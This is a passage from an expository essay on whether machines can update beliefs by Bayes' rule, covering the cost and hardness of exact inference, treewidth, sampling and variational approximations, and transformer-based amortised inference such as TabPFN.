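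The prototype's answers were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone. In another experiment, a language model translated descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table into simulations, which predicted what people thought would fall if someone bumped the table. Agreement with people is a sensible test for a theory of the mind, which is Tenenbaum's main interest, but it doesn't show whether a system updates better than people do. Most people get the cab problem wrong, so a system that agreed with them would be wrong too. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and notes that, in the areas where such models predict people best, human scientists wrote at least part of the code. The engine also can't check whether the language model's assumptions about athletes are accurate.

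Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have a different aim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, partly so that it could block dangerous actions by other AI systems. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory, data)

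Suppose the theory that best fits the data has a 60% probability and implies that an action is harmless, while a rival theory has a 40% probability and implies a 50% chance of disaster. A system that adopted only the best theory would report no risk. Weighting both theories by their probabilities gives a 20% chance of disaster, which could be reason enough to stop.

No computer could list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate the average. They argue that the approximation should approach the correct answer as computing power grows. This assurance is weaker than an exact engine's because users still wouldn't know how far off today's answer is. The proposal also depends on the errors being small in the rare, dangerous cases for which there is least data. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design.

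### Is Bayes' rule the right standard?

The computer scientist Pei Wang disputes the argument's premise that Bayes' rule is the correct rule for a general-purpose machine. In *The Limitation of Bayesianism* (2004) and other papers, he argues that such a machine will always be short of knowledge and time. It must answer questions nobody anticipated, often before it can consult everything it knows, and any of its beliefs may turn out to be wrong. It can't keep all its beliefs coherent, so Wang thinks it unreasonable to call every departure from coherence an error. He also argues that some of the biases Kahneman and Tversky described in people are sensible responses to the same shortages.

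Wang has built an alternative, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It gives each belief two numbers. The first is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the second measures how much evidence there is, typically as n / (n + 1) after n observations. If a coin has landed heads half the time, the first number is 0.5 after either 2 or 2,000 tosses, but the second rises from 0.67 to 0.9995. Wang objects that a single probability of 50% would hide this difference.

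A Bayesian can record the difference too, by spreading probability over the coin's possible rates of heads, much as Howe and colleagues' participants did with their bar charts. The spread is wide after two tosses and narrow after 2,000. Bayes' rule doesn't require reasoners to keep only a single number, so the complaint applies to those who do.

The shortage of time is a better objection, but it confuses judging an answer with judging the reasoner who gave it. A doctor who has ten seconds to interpret a mammogram and says 10% has done well. Her answer is good because it is close to 7.8%, though nobody could fairly blame her for missing the exact figure. Resource rationality, as Griffiths describes it, similarly means using the procedure that gives the best results for the effort available. Bayes' rule can still define the target for a machine that can't reach it exactly.

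For many of the questions Wang has in mind, however, nobody can compute the target or even write down the model that would define it. Bayes' rule can revise a background assumption only if the machine has treated it as uncertain. Designers can still build correct updating into a screening program, but for a machine that must reason about anything, they would have to judge its probabilities mainly by their coherence and by how well they match what happens.

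## How much does exact inference cost?

The simplest machine that always updates correctly would store a table with a probability for every possible combination of facts. When evidence arrived, it would delete the combinations that the evidence rules out and rescale the rest to add up to 1, much as the positive mammogram left 103 women out of 1,000. A table for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ rows, so 10 variables need 1,024 rows and 30 need 1,073,741,824. A detailed medical record could easily contain 300 variables, which would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

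### Bayesian networks

Most facts depend directly on only a few others, and a Bayesian network uses this to shorten the description. It is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Each variable has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entry from each small table gives the probability of any row in the full table. Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, trace such models to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Researchers in artificial intelligence began using them in the late 1970s to model how people combine what they perceive with the meaning they expect.

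Suppose each day is either rainy or dry, and the weather depends only on the day before. The chance of rain is 70% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The full table for 30 days has over a billion rows, but the network needs only one number for the first day and two for each of the other 29, or 59 in all.

Storing the network is cheap, but the machine still has to update. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely on day 1, and all anyone knows is that it rained on day 4. How likely is it that it rained on day 1? One could list all eight histories that end in rain and add up their probabilities. A method called variable elimination removes the days in between one at a time instead:

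1. If day 3 was rainy, the chance of rain on day 4 is 70%. If it was dry, the chance is 20%.
2. Remove day 3. If day 2 was rainy, the chance of rain on day 4 is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55%. If it was dry, the chance is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30%.
3. Remove day 2 in the same way. The chance of rain on day 4 is 47.5% if day 1 was rainy and 35% if it was dry.

The last two figures are the likelihoods of the evidence under the two hypotheses about day 1. Their ratio is 1.36, which turns even odds into a probability of 58%. The same evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for day 3 and 1.8 for day 2, so it is weaker for earlier days.

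Variable elimination saves work by factoring. As Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015) point out in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, a × b + a × c takes two multiplications and an addition, while a × (b + c) takes one of each. Variable elimination factors this way at every step, so it never repeats a sum that many histories share. If the rain had fallen on day 30, there would be 536,870,912 histories to list. Elimination would need 28 steps, each with four multiplications and two additions, which is few enough to do by hand.

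### Treewidth

Elimination takes much more computation when the diagram has loops. Suppose A influences B and C, which both influence D. Removing A leaves a table covering both B and C, because A linked them. In general, each removal creates a table covering every variable that was linked to the removed one, and each extra variable doubles the table's size. *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2026) works through an example with five variables. Removing A leaves a table for B and C, and removing B then leaves one for C and D. The largest table along the way has 8 entries, compared with 32 for the full table.

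The order of removal matters too. If a disease causes 20 symptoms, removing the disease first leaves a table over all 20, with about a million rows. Removing the symptoms first never involves more than two variables at once.

Treewidth is the largest number of other variables that any variable is linked to when it is removed, under the order that keeps this number smallest. Variables that share a child count as linked from the start because the child's table includes them all. The weather chain has a treewidth of 1 however long it is. For yes-or-no variables, the number of steps in exact inference is roughly the number of variables multiplied by 2 to the power of the treewidth. Peyrard and colleagues therefore advise checking a network's treewidth, rather than its size, before giving up on an exact answer.

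*Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (2026) calculates exactly how far influence is likely to spread through a network, and its experiments include networks of 10,000 nodes. Exact calculation is feasible at that size because the networks have a treewidth of only 2. A network of 40 variables that are all linked to one another has a treewidth of 39 and needs a table of about a trillion rows. According to *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2024), two passes through a network give the probability of every variable if the tables are suitably arranged, so a machine doesn't have to start again for each question.

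Limiting the number of parents each variable has, as engineers often do to speed up inference, doesn't guarantee that exact inference will be fast. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (Nie, Mauá and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a square grid, in which no variable has more than two parents but the treewidth is the square root of the number of variables. A grid of 900 variables has a treewidth of 30, which means tables with over a billion rows. Grids like this come up when each variable describes one pixel of an image. Finding a network's exact treewidth is NP-hard, so programs search for a good order in which to remove the variables and use the best one they find.

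### Logic problems in disguise

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so even a cleverer method than variable elimination is unlikely to avoid the exponential growth in computation. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarises his proof, which turns logic problems into networks.

The logic problem is satisfiability, which asks whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every formula. A fast method would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, a class known as NP.

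We can turn the formula (x or y) and (not x or z) into a network by making x, y and z fair coins, with heads meaning true. We then add a variable for each of the two clauses, true exactly when its clause holds, and a final variable, F, true exactly when both clauses hold. If x is true, z must be true and y can be either. If x is false, y must be true and z can be either. So four of the eight equally likely assignments satisfy the formula, and the probability that F is true is 1/2.

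The same construction works for any formula. F has probability 0 if no assignment satisfies the formula and a probability above 0 if at least one does, though with 100 variables it could be as small as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A program that could quickly determine whether a probability in any network is above 0 could therefore solve satisfiability quickly, provided the construction is also quick. If F had 100 clauses as direct parents, its table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, so the construction combines the clauses a few at a time.

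To calculate the probability of F exactly, a program has to determine how many assignments satisfy the formula. Updating also requires counting, because the posterior probability of z given F is the number of satisfying assignments in which z is true divided by the total number of satisfying assignments. Here z is true in three of the four, so learning that F is true raises the probability of z from 50% to 75%.

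Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A computer can quickly decide whether a formula with two variables per clause, like the example, has a solution. But Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting solutions is intractable even for severely restricted formulas, including some that are easy to solve. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, explain why researchers think counting is much harder than satisfiability. A machine that could count solutions instantly could quickly solve every problem in NP and a whole hierarchy of apparently harder problems.

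### Would an approximate answer be easier?

A doctor doesn't need to know a probability to ten decimal places, so it would be good news if rough answers were always cheap. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that they are not. As Huggins sets out, their result covers two ways of being roughly right about a posterior p:

- An absolute approximation lies between p − ε and p + ε.
- A relative approximation lies between p / (1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε).

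Guaranteeing either one is NP-hard. Allowing the program to use random numbers and fail occasionally doesn't help, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized solution, which complexity theorists doubt. For absolute error, artint.info's *Probabilistic Inference* states that guaranteeing any error below 0.5 is NP-hard. A program that always answers 50% has an error of at most 0.5, so no useful guarantee is possible in general.

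Relative approximation is hard because the estimate must be 0 exactly when the posterior is 0, which is enough to decide satisfiability. Absolute approximation can also solve satisfiability, even when the allowed error is as large as 0.49. Suppose a program with that guarantee estimates the probability that a variable x is true, given that the formula F is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true posterior is above 0, so some satisfying assignment has x true. If the estimate is 0.5 or less, the true posterior is below 1, so some satisfying assignment has x false. We can fix x accordingly and repeat with the next variable. If F has a solution, this procedure finds one using one estimate per variable.

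The argument depends on telling the program that F is true. Without that evidence, tossing the coins 10,000 times would give the probability of F to within about a percentage point, however long the formula was. The evidence makes the problem hard because the assignments that satisfy F may be so rare that the tosses never produce one. In this sense, updating on evidence is harder to approximate than predicting what the network will do.

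In 1997, Dagum and Luby published a more encouraging result, a fast randomized method for relative approximation in networks without extreme probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability, depending on the values of the variable's parents. The largest ratio of highest to lowest must not grow too quickly with the size of the network. In the mammogram problem, the largest ratio is about 8.3, the likelihood ratio of a positive result. In the formula network, a clause has probability 1 under some assignments and 0 under others, so the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of relationships close to certainty. But many moderate pieces of evidence can also add up to near certainty, so the method's running time still grows quickly with the amount of evidence.

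Programs that solve satisfiability problems have become very good at the formulas people need to solve in practice, despite the bad worst case. Chakraborty and colleagues asked which kinds of approximation become feasible if a machine can call on such a solver. Among the relaxations already in use, they found that only one provably helps, a randomized estimate with a bounded relative error. They also proposed another for decisions that depend on a threshold. For example, a doctor might order a biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 10%, not order one if it is below 5%, and accept either answer in between. With a solver, a program can make such decisions efficiently with a small chance of error.

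### Is there another way to make inference easy?

Cooper's proof shows that some networks are hard, but leaves open whether some structure other than low treewidth could guarantee fast inference. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) looked for the easiest possible structure at each treewidth. They studied a close relative of Bayesian networks, with undirected links and two-valued variables. Under two assumptions, they proved that for any family of these networks with ever-growing treewidth, some probabilities will make exact inference intractable.

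Their proof uses grids. Inference is NP-hard on some planar networks, meaning those that one can draw on paper without links crossing. Any planar network can be made from a large enough grid by deleting some of the grid's variables and links and merging others. A theorem by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour implies that a large grid can be made in the same way from any network with high enough treewidth. To make the high-treewidth network behave like the planar one, a programmer gives the deleted links no effect and forces merged variables to be equal. A fast inference method for the high-treewidth network would then solve the hard problem on the planar one.

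One of the two assumptions was that a network doesn't need an enormous treewidth to contain a grid of a given size. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote, the best proven bound on the treewidth needed for a g-by-g grid was exponential in g⁵, which was too weak for their argument. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) then proved the assumption in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*, showing that a treewidth of about g⁹⁸ is enough. Hajiaghayi (2026) lowered this to about g⁶ in *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem*.

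The remaining assumption is a slightly stronger version of the claim that P differs from NP, that is, that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast method of solution. It leaves a large gap between what is proven and what existing methods cost. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also derived a minimum running time from the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. With Hajiaghayi's figure, it comes to about 2 to the power of the twelfth root of the treewidth. At a treewidth of 4,096, the twelfth root is only 2, while the exponent in variable elimination is 4,096. For flat networks the exponent is the square root of the treewidth, or 64 in this case, which is much closer. (These figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

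*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves a lower bound for Bayesian networks themselves, also under the exponential time hypothesis. Any algorithm that accepts every network must take time exponential in the treewidth, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, which nearly matches the known methods. The proof lets variables have any number of values, and it doesn't rule out faster algorithms for special kinds of network. Both papers consider the worst probabilities for a given structure, so inference may still be easy in a particular network with high treewidth.

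### Six hundred diseases

Medical diagnosis shows why exact inference can take so much computation. QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of the diagnostic system Quick Medical Reference, is a two-layer network with about 600 diseases and about 4,000 symptoms and other findings. Arrows run only from diseases to findings. Gao (2003), in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, notes that exact inference is generally intractable even with this simple structure. A patient can have several diseases at once, so there are about 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations.

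The difficulty comes from the findings that are present. Suppose flu and malaria each affect 10% of patients independently, each always causes fever, and nothing else does. If a patient has no fever, the machine can rule out each disease separately. If she has a fever, the chance of flu rises to 53%. If a blood test then confirms malaria, the chance of flu drops back to 10%, because malaria already explains the fever. So once the machine knows about the fever, it can't judge one disease without considering the other. With dozens of symptoms that each have many possible causes, almost all the diseases become linked in this way.

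In QMR-DT, each disease a patient has gets its own independent chance to cause a finding. The probability that a finding is absent is therefore a product with one factor for each disease, which is easy to handle. The probability that it is present is 1 minus that product. For two findings with products a and b, the probability that both are present involves (1 − a) × (1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which has four terms. Each further positive finding doubles the number of terms. In 1989 David Heckerman published an exact algorithm that works this way. Its cost grows only in proportion to the number of negative findings but exponentially with the number of positive ones:

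| Positive findings | Terms to add up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion |

A computer can easily do exact inference for a patient with ten symptoms, but it may not be able to for a patient with a long and complicated history, which is where a doctor would most want help.

Gao also showed that random networks of this shape normally have high treewidth, even when they are sparse. If each finding has two possible causes chosen at random, treewidth grows in proportion to the number of diseases once there are more than about 1.2 findings per disease. QMR-DT has almost seven findings per disease, but its links aren't random, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. It still suggests that a large diagnostic network will rarely have low treewidth by chance. Designers can choose a simpler network instead. Nie and colleagues developed methods that learn networks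 with limited treewidth from data, and they cite evidence that such networks describe real data almost as well as networks without the limit. The machine can then update exactly, but it uses a model chosen partly to make the calculations easy.

### Posteriors that no program can compute

All the calculations so far would finish eventually. In a finite network of yes-or-no variables, a program can always list every combination of values. But when observations can be real numbers with infinitely many digits, some posteriors cannot be computed by any program, however long it runs.

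Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved this in 2011. They constructed two random quantities that a computer can easily generate together, and showed that no program can calculate the probabilities of one given the exact value of the other. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question in every case. In outline, the hidden quantity picks out a program, and the digits of the observed number depend on whether and when that program stops. The generator can always produce another digit by running the program a little longer, but calculating the posterior would require knowing whether the program ever stops.

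This rules out an inference engine, however slow, that works for every model a programmer could write. It matters less for ordinary measurements, which always contain some error. A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree, for example, doesn't give the temperature to infinitely many digits. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also proved that the posterior becomes computable if suitably smooth random noise blurs the observation.

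Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, also runs into the halting problem. Solomonoff wanted a Bayesian predictor that needs no human to choose the hypotheses or the prior. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior. Given a sequence such as 01010101, the predictor keeps every program whose output starts that way and weights their predictions of the next digit by their priors. "Print 01 forever" is short, so it has a high prior, while a program that prints these eight digits and then switches to all 1s needs extra instructions and has a lower one.

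The predictor learns well. If any computable process generates the data, even a random one, the predictor's expected squared errors over an infinite sequence of yes-or-no observations add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. But no machine can run the predictor exactly, because that would require determining which programs will eventually produce the observed data and which will run forever without doing so. A real machine's estimates will approach the ideal ones as it runs more programs for longer, but it has no general way to calculate how close they are. The prior also depends partly on human choice, because a program's length depends on the programming language.

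### Do the limits favour people?

The hardness results depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most researchers expect to be true. If P equaled NP, relative approximations of posteriors would become feasible in principle, but exact posteriors might still be out of reach because they require counting. The results about uncomputable posteriors don't depend on whether P equals NP.

These limits don't give people an advantage over machines. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that if P differs from NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as well as computers. Machines could outdo people without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than the ones evolution gave us. They would still face the limits on computation that resource rationality describes in people,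 but they would have more computation available.

Branwen is replying to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems rises so steeply that extra intelligence or computing power would achieve little. Naam has a point about exact inference in the worst case, where a billion times more computing power raises the treewidth a machine can handle by only about 30. But that increase is large compared with what people can manage. Few could handle a treewidth of 5 in their heads, whereas an ordinary computer can handle 20, with tables of one or two million entries.

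Branwen's main objection is that hardness proofs usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer to every possible problem. A machine can avoid some of these demands by using randomness, specializing in the problems it actually meets, or accepting approximate answers. Changing the problem can also help, as when warehouse owners put markers on the floor so that robots don't need good vision. His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

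The argument refutes the claim that complexity prevents machines from surpassing people, but it gives less assurance that a machine's probabilities are accurate. For the world tour, researchers could calculate a length that no route can beat, so they know how good their answer is. If a machine calculates a 30% chance of malaria from a large network, Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee in every case that the exact posterior is anywhere near 30%. The machine could still update better than any doctor, but its users would have to learn that from its record rather than a proof.

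## How good are approximations that a machine can afford?

No fast method can guarantee an accurate posterior for every network, but a method can still do well on most of the problems people give it. Its usefulness depends on how large its errors tend to be and whether people can detect them.

### Simulating and discarding

The simplest method is rejection sampling. For the mammogram problem, a program would do the following:

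1. Invent a woman and give her cancer with probability 1%.
2. Make her test positive with probability 80% if she has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't.
3. Discard her if she tests negative.
4. Repeat many times, and report the share of the remaining women who have cancer.

Out of 10,000 invented women, about 1,030 will remain, and about 80 of those will have cancer. The remaining women are a random sample from the posterior, so the estimate is right on average and its error depends only on how many remain. With 1,030 women, the estimate will typically differ from 7.8% by a little under one percentage point, and four times as many would halve that error.

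The method becomes impractical when the evidence is improbable. Suppose a medical record contains 20 yes-or-no findings, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Any particular record then has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, so only about one simulated patient in a million will match it. Collecting 1,000 matches would take about a billion simulations, and each further finding would double that number. The failure would at least be obvious, because the program would finish with few matches or none.

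### A walk among the possibilities

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) wastes less effort because it moves among possibilities that already fit the evidence. The basic version works like this:

1. Start from any possibility that fits the evidence, and multiply its prior by its likelihood.
2. Propose a small random change, and calculate the same product for the new possibility.
3. If the new product is larger, move there. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stay.
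4. Record the current possibility and repeat. The share of steps spent at each possibility estimates its posterior.

In the mammogram problem the products are 0.008 for "cancer" and 0.09504 for "healthy". From "healthy", the program accepts a move to "cancer" 8.4% of the time, and from "cancer" it always moves back. It therefore spends 7.8% of its steps at "cancer", which is the correct probability, without adding the two products. That addition is trivial here, but for a network of 600 diseases the corresponding sum has 2⁶⁰⁰ terms.

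Roy (2019) explains in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* that, under standard conditions, a chain's distribution approaches the posterior as the number of steps grows, wherever the chain started. Early steps still depend on the starting point, so users often discard them. Successive steps also resemble one another, so 10,000 steps may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent samples. For many common statistical models, mathematicians have proved enough about the chain to justify a margin of error. Without such a proof, users rely on diagnostic checks, which can't guarantee that a chain has run long enough.

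The chain can get stuck in one region. Suppose two diseases, A and B, each affect one person in a million, independently. Either one always causes a particular rash, and nothing else does. A patient with the rash almost certainly has exactly one of the diseases, with a 50% chance of each. A program starts at "disease A only" and at each step proposes adding or removing one disease, chosen at random. Removing A would leave the rash unexplained, so the program always rejects that move. Adding B would give the patient both diseases, which is about a million times less probable than having A alone, so the program accepts about once in a million tries. The chain therefore stays at "disease A only" for two million steps on average, and anyone who stops it after 100,000 will very probably conclude that the patient is certain to have A.

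The usual safeguard is to run several chains from different starting points. A statistic called R-hat compares the variation across all the chains with the variation within each one. It is close to 1 when the two are similar, and users commonly accept values below 1.1, or below 1.01 for a stricter check. But R-hat can also be close to 1 when every chain has failed to reach the same part of the distribution. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) reports an experiment in which five chains started from one of a distribution's two peaks. They passed the check after 4,100 steps, although none had reached the other peak.

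In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) propose calculating R-hat for every pair of chains and grouping the chains that agree. A user can then see whether the chains have settled in two distinct regions or haven't settled at all. The groups don't show how probable each region is, since six chains out of eight may have ended up in one region just because of where they started. The graph also can't reveal a region that no chain has reached. If 5% of starting points lead to a region, eight chains will all miss it about two times in three. More elaborate samplers move between separated regions more easily, but Gu and colleagues note that they can still leave well-separated regions unexplored.

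### Fitting a simpler shape

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The user picks a family of simple distributions, often bell curves with no correlation between the unknowns. A program adjusts the curves' centres and widths until the mismatch with the posterior stops shrinking, and reports the best fit. Peyrard and colleagues describe sampling as an approximate answer to an exact problem, and variational methods as an exact answer to an approximate problem. With enough computation, sampling will approach the true posterior, but a variational method can't get closer than the best member of its family.

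The best fit is usually too narrow, because the standard measure of mismatch penalizes a curve much more for covering possibilities the posterior almost rules out than for omitting possibilities the posterior allows. Suppose two rowers always race together. We can learn from their results how strong they are as a pair but not who contributes more, so if one is stronger than expected, the other is probably weaker. If the posterior is bell-shaped with a correlation of −0.9, the best fit without correlations has the right averages but only √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the right width for each rower. An interval that should contain a rower's strength 95% of the time would contain it about 61% of the time.

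The problem is worse when the posterior has two peaks. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which variational methods concentrated on one peak while MCMC found both. Users accept these faults because the method is fast. Peyrard and colleagues report that in networks with high treewidth, variational methods can be accurate while taking much less time than sampling.

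### Leaving the updating to an engine

Most people who need a posterior don't want to program a sampler, and with a probabilistic programming language they only have to write the model. Gu and colleagues used Stan, a widely used one, to fit regression lines and a model of how a drug moves through the body. In the drug model, the drug enters a central compartment, passes back and forth between it and two outer compartments, and leaves the body. The user supplies three equations, the clinical measurements and priors for the unknown rates, and Stan returns samples of the rates. Its main algorithm is a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make long, well-aimed moves. The algorithm needs unknowns that vary continuously, as rates do, so for a yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a patient has cancer, the programmer has to write out the sum over both possibilities.

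Anyone who uses an engine also inherits its failures. In the drug model, for example, swapping the rates of the two outer compartments doesn't change the predicted amount of drug in the central compartment. The data therefore fit both versions equally well, and different chains may settle on different ones. This doesn't affect forecasts of drug levels, but a doctor who wanted to know one particular rate could get either of two answers.

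Such systems have recently begun to run on the same graphics chips as neural networks. Tenenbaum expects that within two years, Bayesian models of the mind that used to take weeks to program will often take a day or less, with language models helping to write the code.

### Training a network to update

MCMC and variational inference start from scratch on every dataset. Amortised inference instead pays most of the cost in advance, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains. Developers train a neural network on simulated problems, after which a single pass through the network gives an approximate answer to a new one. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced a version called prior-data fitted networks, which they train as follows:

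1. Draw a rule at random from the prior, such as a curve relating one quantity to another, and generate a small dataset from it.
2. Hide one of the outcomes.
3. Have the network assign probabilities to the possible values of the hidden outcome, given the rest of the dataset.
4. Adjust the network so that it would have given the true value more probability, and start again with a new rule.

The network is trained without being given any posteriors. Its penalty on each simulated case is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true answer. If it assigns cancer a probability of q for every simulated woman with a positive mammogram, the average penalty is −0.078 log q − 0.922 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.078, the correct answer. Müller and colleagues proved that, in general, the average penalty equals the average distance between the network's predictions and the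 exact Bayesian ones, apart from a constant. The average is taken over simulated problems drawn from the prior, however, so a large error on a rare kind of problem adds little to it.

They first tested the method on a prior over smooth curves, called a Gaussian process, for which a computer can calculate exact predictions. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made some properties of the curves, such as smoothness, uncertain, so that no exact formula was available. The network came closer to the right predictions than two standard methods. Not counting training, it was over 200 times as fast as one and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as the other, a form of MCMC.

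Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured the errors more precisely. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two puzzles with known posteriors. In one, a secret rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, too many to memorize. After seeing 16 pairs, a correct reasoner gives each of the four remaining outputs a 25% chance, which is 2 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). The network's uncertainty differed from the correct figure by an average of 0.003 bits. In the other puzzle, a hidden state changes at random and the network receives only clues to it. The average error there was 0.000075 bits.

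Those figures slightly overstate the networks' accuracy, because two sets of probabilities can be equally uncertain and still differ. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the networks misplaced 2.7% of the probability for unseen inputs in the pairing puzzle and 1.8% in the hidden-state puzzle. Accuracy also depended on the details of training. Another transformer of about the same size, trained for a comparison of network designs, was off by 0.049 bits on the hidden-state puzzle, and an older design called an LSTM was off by 0.41 bits.

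Reuter and colleagues attempted the harder task of getting networks to sample from the posterior of a model's unknown quantities, whereas Müller's networks only predict new outcomes. They tested whether a classifier could tell these samples from reference samples, which came from an exact formula when one existed and from MCMC otherwise. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could only guess, and 1 means it could always tell the samples apart.

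| Model and data | Best variational method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, simulated data | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Regression, real data | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Hidden factors, simulated data | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Hidden factors, real data | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Clusters, simulated data | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Clusters, real data | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The networks did best on simulated data, which resembled their training problems. On real regressions the difference was negligible, and the variational methods did slightly better on another measure. The networks' advantage also disappeared in larger problems. On simulated data from one kind of regression with 20 unknown coefficients, for example, the network scored 0.96 and the best variational method 0.70. Each kind of model needed its own network, and training took far more computation than running MCMC on the test problems.

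### Problems unlike the training problems

Reuter and colleagues also changed the simulated data without retraining the networks. In one regression, lowering the coefficients' average from 1 to 0.5 and halving their spread worsened the network's score from 0.62 to 0.92. But in another regression, quadrupling the variance of the coefficients hardly changed the score, and most changes had little effect on the networks for clusters. A user therefore can't easily predict which differences from the training problems will matter.

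Agarwal and colleagues trained their hidden-state network on sequences of 20 clues. Its average error rose to 0.0125 bits with 30 clues and 0.0288 with 50, which was almost 400 times the error at 20 clues but still small. They then trained a version without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier clues, in its top two layers. Its error with 20 clues was only 0.0016 bits, so it would have seemed to update almost perfectly if tested only at that length. With 50 clues its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for complete uncertainty among the five hidden states.

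The most developed prior-data fitted network is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, such as one with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. The first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, handles a million rows and 6,000 columns, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark of real tables. TabPFN-3.5 also leads overall on BeyondArena, which includes harder cases. However, conventional neural networks tuned to each dataset still do better on very large tables, and at predicting for a later period or for a group missing from the data, such as a new hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches its best rivals even on these predictions.

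These benchmarks compare predictions with real outcomes, so they show that TabPFN forecasts well, but not that it computes the posterior its prior implies. Prior Labs also tuned the simulated training tables towards kinds of data that earlier models had handled badly. That is good engineering, but it means the prior partly reflects what scores well, not only what anyone believed beforehand.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version, TabPFN 2.5, with Gaussian processes. One test function, Griewank, seems to have suited the Gaussian process's prior. Given 100 points in ten dimensions, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 1% of the outcomes' standard deviation, compared with 51% for TabPFN. With 400 points, TabPFN's error fell to 10%. On another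 function, Rosenbrock, TabPFN's error with 400 points was 11%, compared with 34% for the Gaussian process.

On the Griewank function, TabPFN's intervals were more trustworthy than its predictions. With 100 points, its 95% intervals were about 2.3 standard deviations wide, so a user would have known not to rely on the predictions. On a buckling test with 40 points, the Gaussian process predicted better than TabPFN, but its intervals were only 0.04 standard deviations wide and it incurred heavy penalties for outcomes that fell outside them.

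### How machine errors compare with human ones

The networks' errors on familiar problems are tiny by human standards. Someone who answers 75% to Edwards's bag problem, where the correct answer is 97%, is about 0.6 bits too uncertain. That is 200 times the error in the pairing puzzle, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. But the network without its top layers of attention had a larger error than this person once the sequences grew longer.

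More computation reliably reduces some machine errors, whereas paying people to be accurate helps less reliably. For example, a rejection sampler that keeps a hundred times as many samples has a tenth of the error. But longer runs won't widen a variational method's intervals beyond what its family allows, or prepare a trained network for problems that its developers never simulated.

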